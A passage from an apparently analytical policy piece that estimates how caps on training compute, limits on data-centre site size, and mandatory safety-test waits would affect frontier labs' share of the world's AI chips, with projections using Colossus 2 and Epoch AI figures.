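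Such a cap would also make it easier to stay at the frontier. A lab with a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity could complete the same run in a little over six months, which Epoch AI considers a sensible length for a training run. More developers could then train models as large as the leader's, so the number of frontier developers might well rise.

A limit on the size of sites would affect the largest site's share more directly. If no site could grow beyond the 1.48 million H100e that Colossus 2 had at the end of November 2026, the largest site's share would be 1.1% by January 2028 and 0.5% by November 2028, assuming the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Labs could get around the limit by linking sites, unless the law counted linked sites as one. If the restrictions also discouraged companies from buying chips, the share would fall more slowly. It would be 1.9% in January 2028 if the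 stock grew only 1.5-fold a year.

Rules that slow development without setting a maximum, such as a mandatory wait for safety tests before each larger run, would mostly affect timing. A lab could keep installing chips during the wait and use them for other work, so its share of compute and its largest site might not change. If the wait led companies to postpone new sites by six months, then at current growth rates each site would open with a share of the world's AI chips about 37% lower than planned. The share would hold steady only if chipmakers slowed down too.
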